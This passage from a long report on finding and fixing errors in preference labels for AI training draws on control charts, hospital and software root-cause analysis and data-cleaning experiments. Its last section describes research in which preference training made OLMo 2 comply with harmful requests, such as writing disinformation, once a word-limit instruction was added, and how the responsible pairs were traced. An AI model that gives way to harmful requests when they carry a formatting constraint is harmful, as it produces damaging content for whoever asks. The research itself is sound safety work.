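Six or more errors under the clause would be weaker evidence. The probability of that happening by chance is about 2% for a single clause, but if the team checked ten clauses of this size, the probability that at least one would have six or more errors could be as high as 19%. Adjusting for ten clauses raises the probability for nine or more errors only to about 0.0006. This adjustment doesn't work if the team invents the category after reading the errors, because 12 errors nearly always have something in common. In that case, the team should test the category on a new sample.

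The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the auditors looked equally hard everywhere. Errors would cluster in the clause's pairs if one careless labeler handled most of them or if the clause covered harder questions, even though the clause itself was fine. A low probability is therefore a reason to investigate the clause but doesn't prove that it caused the errors. The team can check this directly by having labelers redo one sample of the clause's pairs under the old wording and another under the new.

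### Item, annotator and situation

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to test several explanations together. They treat a label as a measurement, in the way that survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire, and split the error into three parts:

error = item difficulty + annotator tendency + situation

Item difficulty affects everyone who labels the item. Annotator tendency is a person's lasting habit, such as strictness, and the situation includes passing conditions such as fatigue. These parts add up in log-odds, which a logistic function turns into a probability.

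The researchers applied this to 500 items in which four annotators had judged whether one statement followed from another. They counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for repeated trials. The typical error rate was about 18%. It rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to error and 22% for a trial one standard deviation worse than average. On this task, replacing annotators would have addressed one of the smaller causes of error.

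The error rate was roughly 35% for ambiguous items and 6% for clear ones, a difference of about nine times in the odds. Part of this link is automatic, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. The result also depends on what counts as an error. When annotators reviewed their own labels two months later, they were less likely to reject them on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so many of the "errors" on ambiguous items were probably different readings that the annotators still stood by. The model allows for this by giving each annotator a separate true label, which suits tasks such as judging offensiveness.

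The framework has no separate term for an instruction that everyone shares. When a faulty clause produces a wrong consensus, the model counts a dissenting annotator as wrong. A team can avoid this by measuring errors against an independent expert review and adding the clause as a property of the item. In the invented audit, the odds of an error are about 15 times as high under the clause as elsewhere. With a larger audit, the team could use the same model to check whether the difference remains after allowing for who labelled the pairs and how hard the pairs were.

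### Common causes, special causes and the funnel

The strongest theoretical warning against changing rules comes from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs divided the variation in a process into two kinds, which W. Edwards Deming later named common-cause and special-cause variation. Common causes are always present in the process, while a special cause is something unusual, such as a broken part. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes the two mistakes Shewhart wanted to avoid: treating common-cause variation as if it had a special cause, and overlooking a real special cause. Reducing one mistake tends to increase the other.

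Shewhart's control chart sets limits for normal variation, balancing the risk of reacting to chance against the risk of missing a real change. Suppose a team audits 200 pairs every week and finds 12 errors on average. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.4, so limits three standard deviations from the average run from about 2 to 22. A week with 18 errors is within normal variation, but 30 errors would need a special explanation.

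These categories don't match random and systematic errors exactly. The faulty clause is a common cause because it is part of the process every week, so a chart of weekly totals would stay flat at around 12. The team finds it only by breaking the errors down by clause. For a common cause, Deming advised changing the process itself, which here means a rule-level fix. He warned against adjusting a stable process in response to single results, which he called "tampering".

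Deming demonstrated tampering with a funnel. A person drops marbles through it onto a target, and they scatter at random around the point below. Under the first rule, the person leaves the funnel aimed at the target. Under the second, the person measures each miss and moves the funnel from its current position by the same distance in the opposite direction. Write d(n) for the random deviation of marble n:

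landing point(n) = aim(n) + d(n)

aim(n+1) = aim(n) − landing point(n) = −d(n)

landing point(n+1) = d(n+1) − d(n)

Each marble's miss is now its own deviation minus the previous marble's. The variances of independent deviations add, so the variance doubles from σ² to 2σ², as Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* also reports. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* reproduces 15 drops from Deming's book. The second to fifth marbles landed at −3, 3, 2 and 5 with the funnel left alone, and the same deviations put them at −3, 6, −1 and 3 with the adjustments. Over all 15 drops, the average squared miss rose from 7.6 to 20.7, somewhat more than the doubling expected in the long run.

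Two other rules do even worse. If the person sets the funnel on the opposite side of the target from the last marble, at the same distance, the marbles swing back and forth across the target by growing amounts. If the person aims at the spot where the last marble landed, the marbles wander away from the target without limit. A team that used each batch of labels as the standard for the next would be following the last rule.

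Shraim had student volunteers try something similar with a catapult. When they left it alone, the launches averaged 82.1 inches, and the control limits were 11.1 inches apart. When they could adjust it to hit a target of 80 inches, the average was slightly closer to the target, at 78.9 inches, but the limits were 28.1 inches apart. After they improved the process, for instance by holding the catapult steady, the limits narrowed to 8.9 inches. This was a classroom demonstration with few launches, and practice may explain some of the final narrowing.

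The equivalent in labelling would be a team that sees one labeller choose an evasive answer by mistake and adds "be decisive" to the rubric everyone uses. The next random error goes the other way, so the team adds "admit uncertainty", again changing everyone's instructions because of one person's mistake.

The comparison depends on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The aim is right on average.** If the funnel is off target by a constant distance B, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of B² + σ². The second rule removes the constant part after one drop and gives 2σ². Adjusting after every miss is therefore better whenever B is larger than σ, and a badly wrong rubric can be such a case.
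- **The misses are independent.** Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the harmful situations are uncommon in industries with continuous processes, which have used active control with excellent results for decades. Where disturbances persist, the last miss helps to predict the next. Labelling might behave like this if the mix of prompts or the labelers' habits drift over time.
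- **Each adjustment cancels the whole miss.** If the person moves the funnel by only a fifth of each miss, the variance rises by about 11% instead of 100%, and a constant error still shrinks by a fifth with every drop.

*Deming's Funnel Problem* describes a better method than leaving the funnel alone or constantly moving it. The person drops several marbles without touching the funnel, finds their average landing point, and makes a single adjustment. With 20 marbles, the average squared miss after the adjustment is 5% above σ², however far off the initial aim was. For a rubric, this means collecting errors, looking for a shared direction, and making one change. The invented team did this when it waited until nine errors pointed to the same clause.

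An LLM judge makes tampering easier, because rewriting a prompt and running it again takes little effort. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns that repeated refinement can raise a prompt's score on the examples used to refine it without improving it on new ones. It advises teams to decide in advance how much agreement with expert labels is enough, and to reserve some expert labels for a final check.

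### Training methods that model the errors

Instead of removing errors, a developer can build them into the training method. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose flipping-aware DPO, which gives each pair x its own flip probability e(x). If the language model being trained gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the loss for the pair is

−log[(1 − e(x))p + e(x)(1 − p)]

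This is the formula for random flips whose rate, e(x), varies from pair to pair. A logistic regression estimates e(x) from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the difference between their scores. Training alternates between updating this estimate and updating the language model.

The estimated flip probability controls how strongly each label affects training. When p is 0.6, an ordinary DPO label has a weight of 0.40. The weight falls to 0.33 if the estimated flip probability is 10%, and to zero if it is 50%, at which point the pair has no effect. At 90% the weight is −0.46, and the model trains on the opposite of the recorded label.

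Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels according to a formula based on properties of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped, a small model trained with the method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for Chowdhury and colleagues' correction. With a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 78.9% and DPO 65.0%. The test favoured the method because the simulated flips came from the same kind of formula that it fits, although the researchers gave it only the length features.

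In theory, the method gives the same result as training on clean labels, but only if the flip probabilities are accurate. The proof that their estimate converges assumes that the model already matches the true preferences. In practice, warming up the flip estimate before the main training helped a great deal, raising accuracy in one test from 77–85% to 97–99%.

Luo and colleagues' method gives each pair a reliability weight based on how strongly the model disagrees with its label. They also calculated the limit on what any such method can learn from one label per pair. Even if the true scores are known and flips are as likely as not, the best possible guess about whether a label flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two true scores. That is 27% for a gap of one point and 12% for two. Finding every flipped label in a set of 100,000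 would require gaps of about 11.5 points, far larger than those in close comparisons.

In the language-model experiment, at most half of the labels that the method flagged had actually been flipped. With up to 30% of labels flipped, the trained model still won 53–55% of comparisons against DPO on clean labels. A developer can therefore reduce the damage from random errors without knowing which labels are wrong.

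Systematic errors are harder to model. Both methods need the labels to be right more often than wrong, because a dataset with every label reversed fits the opposite preferences equally well. This assumption is reasonable overall, but it may fail on the questions that a faulty rule affects. The features in flipping-aware DPO record how much two responses differ in length, but not which is longer. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ, but it can't represent a bias toward the longer response. For the faulty clause, the useful feature would be whether the facts settle the question, but a team would have to diagnose the clause before it knew to include that feature.

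## The record of root-cause analysis in hospitals, factories and software

Factories, hospitals and software companies were tracing errors to their causes long before anyone labelled chatbot answers, and some measured the results, which were mixed. Several software companies roughly halved their defects. Hospitals investigated their worst accidents and mostly recommended more training, but the same kinds of accident kept happening.

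### The five whys and the andon cord

The "five whys", one of the best-known methods, comes from the car maker Toyota. An investigator asks why a problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until the answer is something the organisation can change. Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota engineer who made the method famous, gave the example of a machine that stopped because an overload had blown its fuse. The machine was overloaded because a bearing was short of oil. The bearing was short of oil because the oil pump was working poorly, and the pump was working poorly because its shaft was worn. The shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. Fitting a strainer stopped the wear, whereas the machine would have overloaded again if only the fuse had been replaced.

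For the mole pair in the invented audit, the first "why" traces the label to the clause, and the second traces the clause to its writer's wish to discourage evasion. Suppose a third shows that nobody noticed the side effect because the team had tried the clause only on questions with clear answers. The team should then rewrite the clause and also try every new clause on questions that the facts can't settle before labelers start using it.

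Any worker on an assembly line who notices a fault can pull the andon cord, which lights a signal to call a team leader. If they can't fix the fault in time, the line stops. Pulling the cord keeps faulty work from piling up and brings someone to the problem while the evidence is fresh, though they still have to find the cause. Ziegler and colleagues wanted something similar after their reversed reward ran overnight. A team could give its labelers a button to report a clause that leads to an absurd choice, and pause that clause's pairs after several reports.

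### Active failures and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by front-line workers, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers and designers leave in a system. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes his "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole. An accident happens when the holes line up and a mistake passes through every slice.

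*Patient safety and patient assessment in pre-hospital care* lists badly adapted equipment, a lack of resources and poor work schedules among the latent failures. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, that is the active failure. The latent failures might be two similar vials on the same shelf and a schedule that leaves the nurse exhausted, and disciplining the nurse would not change either of them.

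In the invented audit, the clause is the latent condition. If the second labeler and the reviewer also work from it, every layer of checking has the same weakness.

### Ranking the corrective actions

After finding a cause, people still have to decide what to do about it. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide for American hospitals, is named for "root cause analysis and action". Its expert panel included "action" in the name because it considered an analysis pointless unless the hospital acted on it and measured the effect.

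The process starts within 72 hours of a hospital deciding that an event needs a review, and normally takes 30 to 45 days. A team of four to six people draws up a timeline, compares what happened with what should have happened, and asks why they differed. The team interviews the people involved in the event but does not include them. It can't name "human error" as a root cause, because another well-trained person in the same situation could make the same mistake. It then picks corrective actions using a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up in 2001. Actions rank higher the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. In the table, the hospital examples come from the guide and the labelling examples are rough equivalents.

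| Strength | In a hospital | In labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Use tubing that fits only the correct connector; remove unnecessary steps | Make labelers record whether the facts settle the question before they can choose a response |
| Intermediate | Have two nurses calculate a dose independently; use a checklist | Have two people label each pair independently; use a checklist |
| Weaker | Have one person check another's calculation; add warnings; issue a new policy; train staff | Have a reviewer check a label they can already see; send reminders; add a paragraph to the guidelines; retrain labelers |

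Doing a calculation independently ranks above checking someone else's, presumably because people who have already seen an answer are more likely to accept it. Teams that show reviewers the original label use the weaker check.

Some rule-level fixes are also weak by this ranking. A new written policy is a weaker action because staff have to remember it, and the same is true of a rewritten clause deep in a long set of guidelines. Forgetting is less of a problem for an LLM judge, which receives its rubric with every pair, but the judge may still apply the rubric badly. For human labelers, changing the labeling screen is probably more reliable than changing the guidelines.

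The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts that weaker actions are often necessary, but asks for at least one intermediate or stronger action from each review and a measure for every action. If a hospital installed a device that encourages staff to use hand gel, it could check adoption by watching 100 patient encounters over a week and expecting staff to use the gel in 95 of them. To check whether the device worked, it would look for a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass on. For a labeling team, the equivalent measures would be the share of affected pairs it had redone and the error rate in a fresh audit.

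### What hospitals did about their failures

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied small daily failures rather than serious accidents. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were "problems", meaning that something the nurse needed was missing or something was in the way.

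For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for colleagues. This could have left the other unit short, and nobody responsible for the linen supply found out. Only 7% of responses addressed the cause, even though the researchers included cases where a nurse just told someone about it.

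Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospitals could have removed. They had little spare time and put their current patients first, and seven of the nine who discussed working around obstacles said they found it gratifying. Tucker and Edmondson did not think the nurses lacked motivation or that the problems were hard to solve.

These workarounds resemble item-level patches. A labeler or engineer who quietly corrects a bad label may slightly improve the training set but remove the evidence that would have exposed a bad clause. If the invented team had corrected its nine errors one at a time over several months without recording the clause, it might never have noticed what the errors had in common. Logging the original label, the correction and the clause that applied would take little work and preserve that evidence.

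Formal investigations should do better, since hospitals give staff time for them and require a written plan. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, examined all 214 investigations of serious events reported in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes between October 2016 and September 2018. Using an adapted version of the Veterans Affairs ranking, they rated the 760 recommendations:

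- 18 were strong (2.4%).
- 116 were medium (15.3%).
- 626 were weak (82.4%), including 466 for training and education and 104 for further study.

The adaptation was lenient in rating 39 recommendations to review or improve existing policies as medium. Counting them as weak would raise the weak share to 87.5%.

The weak recommendations partly reflect how investigators described the causes. Of the 504 root causes in the reports, 233 concerned staff behaviour, and 152 of these were failures to follow a policy or guideline. Investigators often called such failures "violations" when someone had forgotten a step, and didn't ask why. In one case, unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist contributed to a wrong dose of an antibiotic. The report didn't explain what had been unclear, and recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. The five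 whys was one of the two most common tools in these hospitals, so using it evidently did not ensure that investigators found a cause they could fix by redesigning something. Most of the investigators had received no formal training in investigation in the previous decade.

An American hospital had a similar experience. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 investigations that the 750-bed teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. Among the 106 that included proposed solutions, the most common proposals were training (20%), a change of process (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, investigators concluded that the policy for counting sponges was effective as written. They partly blamed human error and proposed reminding staff of the policy at two meetings.

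Objects left inside patients, medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body all recurred during the eight years, despite repeated investigations. Kellogg and colleagues think this happened because the solutions were poor. Their study can't establish this, because it had no comparison group to show how many accidents there would have been without the investigations.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. None of these measures physically prevented a second lens from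 being in the room, and a year later another surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens.

Several of the reasons they give for such failures would apply to labelling too:

- **Investigators stop where it suits everyone.** Local teams with deadlines and colleagues to protect may settle on a cause that doesn't embarrass anyone or require more than the organisation can do.
- **Nobody follows up.** Estimates of how many recommended actions hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.
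- **Each incident gets its own investigation.** A pattern that would be obvious across 50 incidents is invisible in one.
- **Responsibility is spread over many organisations.** A hospital can't redesign a supplier's equipment, just as an annotation company can't change a client's requirements alone.

Peerally and colleagues recommend professional investigators, analysis of many incidents together, and continued monitoring after a change.

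The hospital ratings describe the kind of action that investigators recommended, not what the action achieved. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, also found that most recommendations were weak, but it found no agreed way of judging whether a recommendation works. The ranking is based on long experience in safety engineering, and these studies did not test it. But the studies show that an organisation can carry out hundreds of root-cause analyses and still respond mainly by asking people to be more careful.

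### Fewer defects in software

Software companies have better data, because they find many defects and can count them before and after a change. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues, 2017) cites reports that causal analysis helped cut defect rates by about 50% at IBM, Computer Science Corporation and Infosys. It also describes a firm of about 25 employees where defects fell by 46% in requirements and 50% in designs. Applying the method took the firm an average of 15.5 hours of work each time.

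The method has six steps:

1. Select a sample of defects.
2. Classify them.
3. Look for systematic errors.
4. Determine the main causes.
5. Propose actions.
6. Record the results.

IBM's defect prevention process also had an action team to carry out the proposals and a meeting at the start of each project stage to tell developers what had changed. The hospital investigations often lacked this follow-through. The invented team's audit followed much the same six steps.

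The figures of about 50% come from before-and-after comparisons, and companies where the method failed had less reason to publish. The figures also don't show whether causal analysis works better than spending the same hours finding and fixing individual defects.

The process had almost vanished at IBM itself little more than a year after the company made it a priority in about 1991, according to Chillarege (2006) in *ODC*. Each defect took around an hour to analyse, and a small product might have 1,000 of them. Chillarege, who worked at IBM for 14 years, thinks the time required was only part of the reason, because the benefits had clearly outweighed the effort. Engineers also grew tired of the process, and their free-form explanations were hard to combine.

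Chillarege's alternative, orthogonal defect classification, has engineers assign each defect to fixed categories, such as its type and the kind of test that revealed it. This takes about four minutes per defect, and a few specialists then look for patterns across all the defects. For 1,000 defects, this reduces the initial work from about 1,000 hours to 67. Chillarege reports that one large IBM product went from roughly 1,500 defects per million lines of code to about 20. Conventional quality work had reduced the rate fourfold before stalling, and the new method reduced it about fifteenfold more over the next few years. He invented the method and sells training in it, so these figures need independent support.

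The approach suits labelling, where errors are numerous and mostly small. A reviewer who corrects a label could also take a minute or two to record the clause, annotator, data source and question type. The team would then save longer investigations for the categories where errors cluster.

*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) reports on work with a large software company that sorted its past defects by the human error behind them, using language models for much of the classification, and gave developers regular feedback on their own patterns. The company also changed its processes and quality checks. Among 19 developers, defects fell 19%, from 0.42 per completed task in the three months before the feedback began to 0.34 in the three months after, and 16 of the developers improved.

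The fall was concentrated in the types of error the feedback targeted, which dropped from 0.22 to 0.14 per task. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 0.20 per task for all other defects in both periods. If the developers had been given easier work or less testing in the second period, the other defects would probably have fallen as well.

Chance could still explain part of the result. If the company targeted the errors that each developer had made most often, some of those errors would have become less frequent anyway, because unusually high counts tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no control group, and Goruslu, who was a consultant to the company, treats the result as a tentative association. The study also can't separate the effect of the personal feedback, which a hospital would rank as a weaker action, from the effect of the process changes.

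Analysis in software companies can be as shallow as in hospitals. Card, the engineer who described the six steps, warns in his slides *Understanding "Why?"* that causal analysis often leads to superficial action or none, even in organisations with well-developed processes, and that people tend to stop at the first plausible explanation. One of his examples is a company that decides how to respond to defect counts before it knows their cause. If the count is low, it inspects the work again, and if the count is high, it gives the person who produced the work more guidance.

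### Security flaws that returned after a patch

Computer security offers the most direct evidence on narrow patches. A software maker that learns of a flaw can block only the attack it has seen, which leaves related flaws for attackers to find, or it can look for the underlying mistake and other places where it occurs.

Google's Project Zero, a security research team, tracks "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploited before the maker had released a fix. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that had already been patched. She judged that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18.

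Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in 2022 (41%) were variants of earlier vulnerabilities. More than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so the software's makers already had a real attack to learn from.

These figures measure the share of known attacks that used a variant, not the share of patches that failed. For every narrow patch that attackers got around, a thousand others might have held. The figures also exclude attacks that nobody detected.

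Attackers also search deliberately for variants of a flaw, which doesn't happen with ordinary labelling errors. The comparison is closer once reinforcement learning begins. If a reward model has learned to overvalue confident answers, patching the medical examples leaves the same flaw in law or finance, and training can push the main model toward overconfident answers in those fields.

### The objection to a single root cause

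Some safety researchers reject the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in complex systems, argued that such systems have many defences and always contain some faults, so a serious accident happens only when several faults combine, none of which would have been enough alone. In his view, singling one out as the root cause reflects people's need for a simple explanation more than it explains the accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that an investigator tracing a chain of events backwards has no natural place to stop, so the choice of where to stop is largely arbitrary. The chain may also leave out how the parts of the system interacted.

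The five whys is especially open to this objection because it usually follows one line of answers, while other plausible lines would lead to different corrections. For the mole pair, asking about the clause led to its writer. Another investigator might ask why the labeler, who may have had doubts, had no way to report them, and conclude that the team needed an andon cord. A third might ask why someone without medical training was judging medical answers, and change who labels what.

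The assumptions in an investigator's accident model also shape the analysis and so influence its findings, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out. The domino model of the 1930s describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person involved, so investigators who use it will tend to find a person at fault. Likewise, a labelling team that looks only at agreement between annotators will tend to blame the annotators, and one that sorts its errors only by rubric clause will tend to blame particular clauses.

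Defenders of root-cause analysis have accepted much of this criticism. The National Patient Safety Foundation calls the term problematic because it implies one cause, and tells teams to keep looking after they find the first contributing factor. Peerally and colleagues also object to the name, but they want to improve the investigations rather than abandon them. Leveson proposes a systems analysis that examines which controls should have kept the system safe and why they did not. For labels, this would mean asking why the pilot, the second labeler and the audit all failed to catch the clause.

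A strong corrective action can also work when the causes are not fully understood. A nurse can't misconnect a tube that fits only the correct connector, even when tired, interrupted or working in poor light. Similarly, a labelling screen on which labellers first answer whether the facts settle the question could prevent some errors caused by the clause and some caused by haste.

The objection is most serious where several causes matter only in combination. A team could then fix one, see little improvement and wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Hospitals can rarely check for this, but labelling teams often can.

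### What a labelling team can do that a hospital can't

A hospital can't repeat an accident with one condition changed, so investigators have to reconstruct what happened from records and memories when they already know the outcome. Card gives three conditions for calling something a cause: it occurs together with the effect, it comes first, and someone can identify how it produces the effect. He adds that judgements about causes always have a large subjective element where people do the work. Investigators may be able to propose a mechanism from a single accident, but they can't learn from it how often the supposed cause and the effect occur together.

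A labelling team can give similar pairs to labelers under different conditions. Suppose the invented team suspects both the clause and the lack of the "both are bad" option that Yeh and colleagues recommended, since some pairs contain two overconfident answers to a question that the facts can't settle. The team randomly assigns pairs to four versions of the task and has experts who don't know the version judge the results. Invented error rates might look like this:

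| | Must choose a response | May answer "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Old clause | 22% | 18% |
| New clause | 12% | 4% |

The new clause alone lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points, and the new option alone lowers it by 4. If these effects added up, making both changes would leave an error rate of 8%. The actual rate is 4%, so the two changes reinforce each other, which is the kind of joint cause Cook had in mind.

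With 200 pairs in each version, the effect of the clause would be clearly distinguishable from chance, at about 2.7 standard errors, but the extra gain from combining the changes would not. For that gain to reach two standard errors, the team would need about 1,200 pairs per version, or 4,800 judgements in all, plus the experts' time. A team that only wants to know which version to adopt needs far fewer.

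The team can then test whether the errors affect the model. It labels a larger set of pairs under the old and new conditions, trains one reward model on each set of labels from the same starting point, and compares the two on a held-out test. Because results vary between training runs, the team should train each version several times. These runs take little compute for a small reward model but a lot for a large main model.

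A labelling team also has more errors to study than a hospital does. The Hong Kong hospitals had 214 serious events of many types in two years, whereas the invented training set has thousands of wrong labels under a single clause. The team can also redo its past work by applying a rewritten clause to old pairs and training again, while a hospital that redesigns a connector protects only future patients.

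Hospitals have the easier task in other respects, because everyone agrees that a wrong lens is an error, while careful people often disagree about which of two responses is better. The experts' verdicts define what counts as an error in the experiment with four versions, so if the experts share a bias, the test will favour whichever version reproduces it.

Rerunning the labelling also can't test every cause. A team can compare the old clause with the new one in a few days, but it can't rerun the meeting in which someone approved the old clause without trying it on unsettled questions. Like a hospital, the team has to investigate such causes through records and interviews, then change how it approves clauses and see whether later ones cause fewer errors.

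## Experiments that edit preference data and retrain the model

The most direct way to test a correction is to retrain the model on the corrected data and see what changes. Several research groups have done this with public datasets. Most compared ways of removing, relabelling or replacing individual items, and a few also changed a whole source of data. Item-level patches worked when a limited set of examples caused the fault, but mostly failed when the cause was spread across the dataset or lay in an earlier stage of training.

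### Removing or flipping suspect pairs

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, a comparison of 13 automatic cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. Most of the methods look for labels that seem wrong, then remove the pair or flip the label. Yeh and Li used DPO to train Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on each cleaned dataset. They then scored the trained model's responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

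The best method had six public reward models vote on each pair and removed the pair if more than half preferred the rejected response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses to harmful prompts, this raised the average reward from 6.318 to 8.478. Flipping the labels on the same pairs instead of removing them lowered the average reward to 3.179. The table also includes a stricter version, which acts only when all six models prefer the rejected response.

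| Dataset | Original data | Majority rejects label: remove | Majority rejects label: flip | All six reject label: remove | All six reject label: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

Yeh and Li tested five methods of detecting bad labels, both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels. Removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping can't help when both responses are bad, as in many of the unreliable HH pairs. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had rejected and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up.

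Training on cleaned data gave a lower average reward than training on the original data in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the reward on all four datasets. With four other base models, it again raised the reward on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but the results on the other two datasets were mixed.

The pairs that all six models reject are a subset of those that the majority rejects, and their labels should be the most clearly wrong. Yet removing only this subset from PKU-SafeRLHF nearly halved the reward, while removing the larger group raised it by a third. This difference is hard to explain. The scoring is probably not the cause, because two other reward models gave the same pattern. Results may vary a lot between training runs, and the scores were published without margins of error.

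The scores also lack a control that removes the same number of pairs at random, so some of the gain might come from training on less data. And since reward models both chose the pairs and scored the results, a preference they share could look like an improvement. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare responses from the cleaned and original models. But they counted ties in favour of the cleaned model, which is how the model trained on flipped PKU-SafeRLHF data could get a "win-tie rate" of 55% with only half the original reward.

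### Replacing bad example responses

A patch can also replace the response itself. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tried this with supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, in which a model learns to imitate example responses called demonstrations. They assumed that both the demonstrations and the judge who compares responses are unreliable, and asked whether a developer should use the comparisons for DPO or to repair the demonstrations. Their method for repairing them has five steps:

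1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it can't repeat errors it has memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset in each round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the updated data, and repeat.

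The researchers tested this on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, using small models in place of unreliable people to supervise models of up to 70 billion parameters. Repairing the demonstrations beat DPO in all four set-ups, and DPO added little or nothing to supervised fine-tuning. When the comparisons were unreliable, the model learned the judge's mistakes unless DPO strongly penalized drifting from the starting model. But the same penalty kept the model from unlearning the errors in the demonstrations. Training from scratch on better data avoided this problem.

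A smaller test with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described a forest that is missing from maps. Another worker later replaced that description with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

The judge was essential, because replacing demonstrations without using it made the model worse. It also has to choose correctly more often than not, and a faulty rule like the one in the invented audit can prevent that. Ye and colleagues did not test changing the judge's instructions.

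### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, comes closest to directly comparing item-level patches with a source-level fix. Xiao and Aranguri worked on OLMo 2 7B, whose developer, the institute Ai2, publishes the training data and versions of the model saved between training stages. Ai2 points out that researchers can use such open models to find out by experiment which training choice caused a behaviour.

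Xiao and Aranguri noticed that DPO had made OLMo 2 comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse, when those requests came with a formatting instruction. Both before and after DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request added "no more than 50 words", the pre-DPO version still refused every time, but the DPO version complied in 95% of attempts.

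An automatic process produced the 378,000 preference pairs used for DPO. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers using a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers used data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. Their version relies on activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. They collected 150 prompts for which only the DPO version complied, and only when the format instruction was present. Then they computed two kinds of vector, using the activations of the model from before DPO:

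behaviour vector v = average over the 150 prompts of [activations(response after DPO) − activations(response before DPO)]

pair vector d = activations(accepted response) − activations(rejected response)

The behaviour vector, which they call a probe, describes how DPO changed the model's responses to these prompts. Each pair vector describes the change that one pair encourages. The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two:

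score = (v · d) / (|v| |d|)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change, a score near 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative score means the pair pushes the other way. Scores in the dataset ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added the probe to the earlier model's activations while it was answering. This made the earlier model comply with harmful requests too, but again only when they included a format instruction.

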